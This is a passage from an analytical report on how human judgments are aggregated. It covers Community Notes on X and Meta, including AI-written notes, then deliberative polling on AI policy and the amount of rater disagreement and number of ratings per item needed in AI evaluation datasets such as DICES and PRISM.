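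DiResta describes the result as a partisan veto over a basic fact check. A threshold that stops one side from imposing its view on the other also lets either side block a note. That is reasonable when the dispute is about values, but it works badly when the question has a known answer and many people on one side are committed to a wrong one.

### Notes that disappear

Passing the threshold once doesn't guarantee that a note will stay up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes proposed before July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10.0%, and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Only about 7% of proposed notes appeared and stayed up.

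Some notes would disappear even if raters never changed their behaviour, because X keeps rechecking scores and a note can pass the threshold through a chance run of favourable ratings.

Chuai and colleagues also found that the number of ratings rose sharply once a note appeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative. Counterfactual estimates suggest that the opponents' ratings contributed substantially to notes disappearing. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential or left-leaning users.

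These data can't establish why the opponents reacted. They may have voted against notes they knew to be accurate, sometimes because an influencer asked them to. Or the first raters may have been unrepresentative, in which case the newcomers gave a better picture of opinion and X was right to withdraw the notes. The data end before March 2025, when X began delaying notes that looked likely to lose their status, so the current rate may be lower.

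### AI writers and human raters

Until September 2025, only people could propose notes. X then let developers connect AI programs that draft them, but volunteers' ratings still determine which notes appear. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86.0%, according to Miller and colleagues. They compared the periods before and after the change, so other changes on X during that year may explain part of the growth.

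In June 2026, X's own AI program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes but 52% of the notes X showed. Its notes received 55% of the views of shown notes but only 22% of all ratings. Other writers' notes received nearly four times as many ratings per note shown.

R Street found a similar advantage for AI writers in general. X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. AI writers used 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human writers.

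AI programs and people don't write about the same posts, so these gaps don't measure quality alone. The Community Writer picks posts that seem likely to get a successful note, filters its drafts with models trained on past ratings, and deletes notes that start badly. A person who corrects a disputed election claim may use up hundreds of ratings on a note that never passes, but writing it could still be worthwhile.

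On politics, 15.8% of AI notes appeared, compared with 5.7% of human notes. Raters were also less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or speculative. Careful wording may therefore win some agreement across party lines, though most political notes from AI writers still did not appear. DiResta (2026), who ran an AI note writer, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that an accurate, neutral note often isn't enough on an intensely partisan subject.

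The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Raters gave this reason in about half of the ratings that marked an AI note unhelpful. For example, one AI note correctly stated the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that marked an AI note as unnecessary.

X tries to limit this waste by tying each AI writer's daily quota to the volunteer ratings that also influence which notes appear. A writer's score is its number of Helpful notes minus its number of Not Helpful notes, divided by its total notes, excluding undecided notes with few ratings. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

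AI writers seem to have added to human work more than they replaced it, at least at first. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout R Street's study. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a shown note had no human proposal, and 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as cases where people saw the AI note and were content with it. People may also have stopped trying to compete because the AI note arrived first.

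Authorship has become much more concentrated. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. DiResta reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers. The threshold still requires varied raters but not varied writers, and raters can only choose among the notes proposed.

### Meta's programme

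Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, ended its US partnership with professional fact-checkers in 2025 and introduced its own version of Community Notes, built on X's open-source algorithm. According to company figures cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), the program had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes by September 2026, and more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July.

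Those totals are a poor measure of how well the programme corrects falsehoods, because someone who saw a note may also have seen a dozen false posts without one. A note also doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker did.

Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day in the US as it did under the fact-checking programme. It publishes about 240 notes a day, so the old programme would have labelled about 120 posts a day. But Mündges points out that Meta put fact-checking labels on about 49 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025 alone, or some 135,000 a day. Presumably Meta isn't counting the copies of debunked posts that its software labelled automatically, each of which now needs its own note and raters.

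*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) independently checked posts that professional fact-checkers at the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts carried a community note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. The check covers only posts that AFP chose to debunk, so it would miss accurate notes on others.

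The US midterms of November 2026 were the programme's first national election. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the vote. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered only opinions or unnecessary context, so agreement among raters didn't guarantee that a note corrected anything.

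Nobody outside Meta can calculate how many good notes failed during the campaign, because Meta's public dashboard includes only notes that passed. In September 2025 the company said that about 6% of notes were published. X releases its hidden notes and their ratings, so researchers could diagnose the deadlock in Los Angeles.

### The Oversight Board's advice

Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content policies, where it should avoid introducing Community Notes outside the US. In March 2026 the Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. The Board advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or protracted conflict, those with a history of large disinformation networks, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta not to introduce notes in repressive countries with weak civil societies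 until Meta can show that it protects contributors' privacy.

The Board also urged extreme caution in countries where a single axis can't describe the divisions that drive political violence. Two majority groups there may disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, so a hostile note about that minority could pass because it appeals to both. This is a serious objection to inferring diversity from past disagreements, although the Board had only limited evidence that it happens in practice.

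The Board doubted that notes could do much against harmful misinformation, given how few appear and how late. Meta had given it only high-level figures, in confidence, so the Board did not evaluate the US programme and relied mostly on research about X. In one study it cites, X never showed the accurate notes proposed for 74% of misleading posts. In another, five high-profile accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the UK riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings, and only one of those posts received a note.

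Meta accepted the recommendation "in part" in its *Community Notes PAO* (June 2026). It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but didn't commit to excluding any particular country.

Three months later, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The countries include Nicaragua, which seems a clear example of the repression the Board had in mind. The public can't see any notes during the test, and professional fact-checking continues for now. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what publication rate, delay or coverage of viral falsehoods would count as success, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

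## How does deliberative polling secure breadth before the judgment begins?

Community Notes lets volunteers rate whatever they like and checks afterwards whether a note's supporters were varied enough. The organisers of a deliberative poll instead start by choosing people who resemble the population, then give them information and time to discuss it, and only then ask for their judgment. They know who is in the group, so they don't have to infer its breadth from past votes. But they have to persuade hundreds of strangers to give up a weekend, and most of the people they approach say no.

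### From the first survey to the second

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Organisers have since used it more than 150 times, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

The organisers survey a random sample of the population on an issue and invite its members to a weekend event, in person or by video. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance. At the event, participants meet in small groups, often of about ten people. A moderator keeps the discussion civil and encourages quiet members to speak. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and all the participants hear the answers. Each participant then answers the original survey again, and the groups don't have to reach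 a verdict.

A control group answers both surveys without attending the deliberation. If a scandal breaks between them, it may change opinions in both groups, so the organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change.

The Stanford lab interprets the changes in participants' opinions as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. This interpretation holds only if the participants resemble the public in the ways that matter and the briefing is fair. The method has a target for the number of participants and a diversity threshold for recruiting them. It has no agreement threshold, and someone else decides what to do about the percentages it produces.

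### Who accepts the invitation

A simple random sample may have too many men or too few young people by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing the right number of people at random from each.

Refusals are a bigger problem. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, studied how organisers recruit citizens' assemblies, which are smaller panels of randomly chosen residents who write policy recommendations. Typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited accept, and graduates accept more often than others. People with free time, an interest in politics or confidence in front of strangers presumably also accept more often.

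Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people, of whom 30% are graduates. If 5% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept, the pool of volunteers has 150 graduates and 140 non-graduates, so 52% are graduates. To fill a panel of 40 that matches the population, the organisers set a quota of 12 graduates and 28 non-graduates. A graduate who volunteered then has an 8% chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a 20% chance. These unequal chances offset the difference in acceptance rates, so graduates and non-graduates who received a letter had the same average chance of ending up on the panel, 0.4%.

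Quotas correct only for attributes that the organisers measure. If the non-graduates who volunteer are unusually keen on politics, the panel will have the right number of non-graduates but too many political enthusiasts. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about random selection, questions whether quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool.

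### Filling quotas with a fair lottery

Organisers usually want a panel to match the population on several attributes at once. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of education and three types of area make 120 combinations, so a panel of 40 can't have a member from each. Organisers can instead set a minimum and maximum for each attribute separately, such as 19 to 21 women.

These quotas can make equal chances impossible. Suppose five people volunteer for two seats, and the panel must have one woman, one man, one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are a woman with a degree, a woman without one, a man with a degree and two men without. Only three panels are valid:

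| Panel | Chance in the fairest lottery |
|---|---|
| Woman with a degree, first man without | 1/3 |
| Woman with a degree, second man without | 1/3 |
| Woman without a degree, man with a degree | 1/3 |

Without quotas, a lottery for two seats among five people could give everyone a 40% chance. Under the quotas, the woman with a degree sits on every panel that includes either man without one, so her chance is always the sum of theirs. If each of those men had a 40% chance, hers would be 80%. The fairest lottery gives her a two-thirds chance and everyone else a one-third chance.

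Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program, LEXIMIN, that finds such lotteries for real panels. It makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and calculates the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no other panel would improve it.

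LEXIMIN replaced an earlier program at the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. The old program filled seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a problem with the quotas later. This worked well enough for finding a valid panel, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In a pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%. The lowest chance for any volunteer was at most 0.03% under the old program, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

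The people the old program rarely chose tended to have many attributes that were common among the volunteers. The program could therefore exclude the same type of person repeatedly, even though every panel met its quotas. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that some of these people would have had to volunteer at about 100 times the average citizen's rate to make up for their low chance of being chosen, which is impossible when the average rate is at least 2%.

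An assembly in Michigan also let volunteers check their chances. The organisers converted the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

### What a sample of 500 reveals about a small minority

Even a perfectly representative sample may be too small to show what a minority thinks. In a sample of 500, a group that makes up 4% of the population supplies 20 people. If they are evenly divided on a proposal, the 95% margin of error is:

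1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

If 12 of the 20 minority participants support the proposal, support in the minority as a whole could plausibly be from about 38% to 82%. The margin of error for the full sample is only 4.4 points, so the overall result can look precise even though the minority's opinion is very uncertain.

A margin of error of five points for the minority requires about 385 of its members, which would take a proportional sample of 9,600 people. Recruiting extra members of the minority is much cheaper. With 200 of them, the margin is about seven points. The organisers then give each of these people less weight when they calculate the national result, so that the minority still counts for 4%.

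The small number also affects the discussion. If organisers randomly divide the 500 people into 50 groups of ten, about 33 groups will have nobody from the minority. Most participants would then discuss a policy without hearing from the people it affects most, except through the briefing and the experts. Organisers could place minority members in pairs so that nobody is the only one in a group, but then at least 40 groups would have no minority members.

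### America in One Room

In September 2019, researchers brought 523 registered American voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the organisers used stratified sampling to choose both the participants and a control group of 844 people.

Before the weekend event, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of the 49 proposals. Afterwards, they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these movements were statistically significant, according to Stanford News (2021). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) presents this as evidence that deliberation can reduce partisan hostility to the other side's policies.

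This is encouraging, but the parties can move closer and still disagree. If they start 60 points apart and finish 45 points apart, the proposal might still fail under a rule requiring a majority in each party. The control group also can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. To separate the effect of discussion from that of reading, the organisers would need another group that received the briefing but stayed at home.

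### Polls about AI

Most of the deliberative polls on AI have involved the same lab at Stanford, often with Meta.

| Poll | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on AI chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| Meta forum on AI agents | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| National poll on AI regulation | October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado |
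| Industry-wide forum on AI agents | November 2025 | 503 in India and the US |
| Meta forum on AI glasses | November 2025 | 319 in the US |

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the rest as a control group. The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

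Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. That conclusion seems too strong, because YouGov's panels consist of people who chose to join them, and fewer than one in ten of those interviewed deliberated. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which was probably well above the public's rate.

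The control group matters a lot here. One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, even without telling the person. Americans rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| Control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.60 |

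People who had not attended changed more than a third as much as the participants did. American participants' average ratings changed significantly on 16 of all 36 proposals in this comparison, but the change significantly exceeded the control group's on only four. It did so on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Subtracting the control group's change adds some random error, so this test can miss small effects. Still, about two of 36 proposals would pass it by chance alone, so the evidence that the American event changed opinions is fairly thin.

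The control group was also an imperfect comparison. Only 39% of the people invited to the event completed it, while 74% of the control group completed the much easier task of answering another survey. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated, perhaps because different sorts of people stayed in each group.

Participants' final opinions can be informative even if they barely changed. In all four countries, at least 78% wanted chatbots to use past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their history. Only 34% of the Americans supported doing so without telling users.

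The 2025 polls covered newer technology. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The poll had only 52 participants, so its margin of error is about 14 points. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the industry-wide forum favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if a person had to approve the final action. The lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

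The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for letting the wearer control when AI glasses record rose from 72.5% to 85.5% at the forum on the glasses. Opposition to glasses that determine automatically when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Much of that increase in opposition came from people forming an opinion rather than reversing one, since the share with no answer fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. The lab surveyed a control group but published only its pre-event comparison with the participants, so readers can't tell how much of the change the forum caused.

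Participants also learned less about the technology than the term "informed opinion" suggests. The share who could correctly describe the most advanced AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. People may not need to know this to judge whether they want a stranger's glasses to record them, but they might need it to judge whether a company's promises about data are plausible.

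### Pressure inside the groups

A confident speaker may sway a small group, or members may hide an unpopular view. Discussion among like-minded people can also make them more extreme. Deliberative polls partly protect against these problems because organisers mix people with different views and ask each person for an individual answer instead of a group decision. The two parties in America in One Room moved closer together, which suggests that discussion doesn't generally drive people to extremes.

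The Stanford events on AI used a video platform with an automated moderator, which manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people and steps in when someone is uncivil. Over 90% of participants in the AI glasses forum agreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part. However, 20% agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. That share is large enough to take seriously, though these participants might have been wrong, perhaps because they mistook a prompt to consider the other side for pressure.

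Discussion also makes participants less independent, even if nobody feels pressured, because people in the same group hear the same anecdotes and the same mistakes. If answers correlate at 0.1 within groups of ten, 500 participants are equivalent to about 263 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of raters. Chang and colleagues treat every participant as independent in their significance tests, so some of the changes they report as significant might not pass a test that accounts for this correlation.

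### Who writes the questions

An organiser can influence the result without misleading anyone by choosing what to ask. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum, and it sets the agenda for its forums, looking for topics that are important, difficult and broad. The results of the glasses forum cover who should control recording and who should make the rules, but not whether companies should sell such glasses at all. Participants can ask the experts their own questions but, unlike on Polis, they can't add proposals to the survey.

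Organisers reply that outsiders check the materials. For the industry-wide forum, reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and academics from India. Their review helps ensure that each listed proposal gets a fair hearing, but it can't do much for proposals left off the list. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Companies with products to sell would then not choose the agenda, though someone would still have to.

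### Whether the new opinions last

If participants return to their old views within months, it is unclear which views a decision-maker should follow. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Organisers at the Stanford Woods Institute, who ran a later poll on climate change, say earlier projects found that the effects weakened somewhat but were also surprisingly persistent. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, treats the more moderate attitudes from America in One Room as a short-term effect and asks readers why people went back to their old views.

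The event seems to have had a longer effect on behaviour. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared participants and controls again nearly a year later and found large effects on turnout and voting. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* links these effects to people following politics more closely.

Fading doesn't necessarily discredit the opinions people held at the end of the weekend. A juror may forget most of the evidence within a year of a trial, but we don't expect courts to delay verdicts to see whether jurors' views last. Fading does weaken the claim that the result shows what the public wants, because most of the public didn't attend and even the people who did may no longer agree with the result.

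### Results that nobody has to follow

The companies have promised to consider the results, but they haven't promised to follow them. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote on Meta's behalf, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, that the 2023 forum would "complement" advice from experts and others, and that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings. Meta now says the forums inform its products and policies and that it will publish updates on their effects. Its example of a direct effect is "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds, which followed a 2022 forum on bullying. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings without committing Meta to any specific change.

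These forums fall short of Coyne's "mini-legislature" because the companies haven't agreed to be overruled. Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion, since participants may not know what is technically feasible and a weekend's survey can't cover every case. But a company that keeps complete discretion can publicise the results it likes and quietly review the others.

Governments rarely bind themselves in advance either. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018) finds that only a handful of deliberative reforms have had a lasting impact. Ireland is an exception. Assemblies commissioned by its national legislature led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The Irish public made the final decision in referendums, so the assemblies did not need to be the only source of authority.

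When a group votes on specific recommendations, it is at least easier to see which ones officials ignore. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* (2026).

A company could get the same clarity from a deliberative poll by announcing an agreement threshold beforehand. Suppose Meta had promised in 2023 to adopt any proposal that at least 60% of participants in every country supported after deliberating. The proposal to use past conversations, with notice and the ability to delete them, would have passed with support between 78% and 88%. A proposal to personalise answers using people's wider online activity, with their permission, would have failed because only 58% supported it in Germany,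 compared with 83% in Brazil, 80% in Spain and 71% in the US. With about 400 German participants, the margin of error was roughly five points, so Meta would also have needed to decide in advance whether a result that close to the threshold counted as a failure or called for a larger sample.

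## How much do raters of AI answers disagree, and how many does each item need?

A split among people who rate AI answers is harder to interpret than a split in a deliberative poll. Poll participants have a weekend to understand the question, so a 58–42 split at the end is probably a difference of opinion, whereas raters often spend only a minute or two on each answer.

Suppose ten people rate the car-ban pair and six prefer answer A. The same 6–4 vote could arise in different ways. The other four may have clicked without reading. They may have judged which answer was more neutral, while the six judged which was more useful. Or all ten may have read carefully and understood the task the same way, but four of them think a chatbot shouldn't recommend policies.

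More raters help with careless errors but not with an ambiguous question. A thousand raters would show how many people read the question each way, but the developer would still have to rewrite it. If raters disagree because their values differ, there is no error to remove. Adding raters then gives a more precise measure of the split, but the result depends on which groups they come from.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies to reduce careless errors and confusion. They also warn against using overly strict rules to eliminate disagreement. Researchers at UCLA once wrote such strict rules for rating television violence that raters agreed with each other but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have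 done.

The causes of disagreement can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that people from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. A developer who sees two groups disagree might then attribute it to a clash of values when the question was badly written.

### 123 people and the same 350 conversations

A developer needs individual ratings to investigate any of this, but most datasets keep only the majority label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published an unusually complete set in *DICES Dataset*. They asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters across four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously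 fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

The company's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. With 104 raters per conversation, chance can't explain much of that gap, and adding more raters wouldn't close it. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a stricter standard than the public's.

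Some of the disagreement within the crowd may come from the scoring. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and one "yes" was enough to count as an unsafe rating. Someone who wrongly ticks "yes" on 2% of questions would end up rating 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

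### 1,500 people and their own questions

The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, has the opposite design. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or a controversial subject. They rated up to four answers with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater.

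In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values. Those scores averaged 54 and varied widely.

PRISM covers a broad range of people, but it can't show how much they disagree about any particular answer, because no two of them rated the same one. If Brazilians give lower scores than Germans, they may have stricter standards or have asked harder questions.

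*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the same people in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

They also compared a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings with one adapted to each person's own ratings. The adapted model scored only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. If lasting personal differences caused most of the disagreement, we might expect a bigger advantage. But PRISM has fewer than 50 ratings per person on average, which may be too few for a model to learn someone's tastes.

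### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people compared the same answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

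They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
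| Whether an answer is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and underspecified prompts, not from rater error, so raters in the minority aren't necessarily wrong. Most of these preferences are about style, such as wanting a 50-word answer about necklaces, rather than moral principles, so they are "differences of value" only in a loose sense.

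The method may also understate carelessness. The "mistakes" category covers errors in the AI answers, and the list has no category for a rater who wasn't paying attention. If someone clicks at random on a pair where one answer is longer, a researcher looking for a reason can easily attribute the choice to length.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Some training methods keep the disagreement instead of reducing the raters' judgments to one label.

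Disagreement is also common in more recent datasets, but it varies a lot by task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five gave the same label only about 25% of the time. The scale had more than two options, so the raters may have nearly agreed on some of the other turns. By contrast, nine people scored 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so the researchers learned hardly more from nine ratings per response than they would have from one.

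### Experts and crowds

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed MultiPref, where two screened experts and two ordinary crowd workers had rated each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

Two people are too few to represent a pool, so this is only weak evidence that expertise changes the judgment. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowd workers prefer A on every pair. Where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the two groups would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. So the 9.2% could arise even if opinion were split identically among experts and crowd workers. The gap in DICES is better evidence of a real difference because one of the groups compared has 104 people.

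Most of these reversals cancelled out in the averages. Jha ranked six language models by the experts' labels and again by the crowd's, and the order was the same. With ten models, however, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A developer can therefore get a fairly stable ranking from individually unreliable labels, at least if the models' scores are far enough apart. Averaging helps much less when the labels are training data, because the model learns from each individual label.

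### More items or more ratings per item

A developer who pays for a fixed number of ratings has to trade off the number of items (N) against the number of ratings per item (K). With 1,000 ratings, the developer could get one rating for each of 1,000 conversations, or 20 for each of 50.

If the developer only wants an average score, more items are better. Let σ_I² be the variance between items and σ_R² the variance between ratings of the same item. If different people rate each item:

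variance of the average score = σ_I² / N + σ_R² / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the developer divides the budget, while the first term shrinks as N grows. If both standard deviations are 20 points, the average has a standard error of 0.9 points with 1,000 items and 2.9 points with 50.

But an average doesn't show how people divide on each item. Suppose the developer is choosing between two AI judges that label conversations safe or unsafe, and 60% of people would call each conversation safe. Judge P matches the public by answering "safe" 60% of the time on each conversation. Judge Q always answers "safe".

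| How the developer spends 1,000 ratings | Judge P | Judge Q | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations, one rating each: share of matching labels | 52% | 60% | Q |
| 50 conversations, 20 ratings each: share of matching majority votes | 70% | 81% | Q |
| 50 conversations, 20 ratings each: average gap between the shares saying "safe" | 12 points | 40 points | P |

With one rating per conversation, Q matches the human rater whenever the rater says "safe", which is 60% of the time. P matches only 52% of the time, because both say "safe" in 36% of cases and both say "unsafe" in 16%. Collecting more conversations would only make the developer more confident in Q.

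In the other two rows, the developer also collects 20 answers from each judge. Q still wins when the developer compares majority votes, because a majority vote leaves out the 40% who disagree. P wins only when the developer compares the full split of opinion. P's 12-point gap comes entirely from chance in drawing 20 ratings.

A single rating per conversation also can't show whether raters would split 60–40 on each of 1,000 conversations or all agree that 600 are safe and 400 are unsafe.

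However, 50 conversations may miss rare problems. If a judge fails badly on a topic that makes up 1% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten examples, but a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none.

### What the simulations found

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with statistical models fitted to five real sets of ratings, including DICES. In each simulation, one AI model answered as people do and another did worse because its answers were partly random. They looked for the fewest total ratings needed to tell the two apart, by the usual standard that a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

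For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always included more than ten per item. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five ratings per item are therefore often too few.

The answer depends heavily on the scoring method. These are the results of Pandita and colleagues for DICES when the worse model's answer probabilities were 30% noise:

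| Scoring method | Smallest budget | Best K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: do the majority votes match? | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Wins: which model is closer to the human split, item by item? | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Total variation: how far is the model's split from the human split? | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| KL divergence: a distance that heavily penalises missing a common human answer | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

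The finding about more than ten ratings per item comes mostly from total variation, which usually needed the smallest budget. For accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. Even for total variation, the recommended number depends on the statistical goal. With 500 ratings on DICES, 80 per item gave the strongest evidence that the models differed, but seven per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for the size of the difference.

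Three or even six conversations are too few to test a chatbot's safety. Such small numbers look adequate in the simulation because it adds the same proportion of noise to every item, so any few items reveal the flaw. But real models may do well on most subjects and badly on a few. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of error or check the results by collecting new ratings.

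A budget of 1,000 is also enough only when the models differ substantially. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common scoring methods. Pandita and Homan (2026) summarise the same line of work in *Thesis Proposal*. With 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

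### When the same people rate everything

The formula for the average score assumed new raters for every item. In practice one person often rates hundreds of items, and a lenient person is lenient on all of them. If the same K people rate every item, and σ_L² is the variance in their leniency, the formula gains a term:

variance of the average score = σ_I² / N + σ_L² / K + σ_R² / (N × K)

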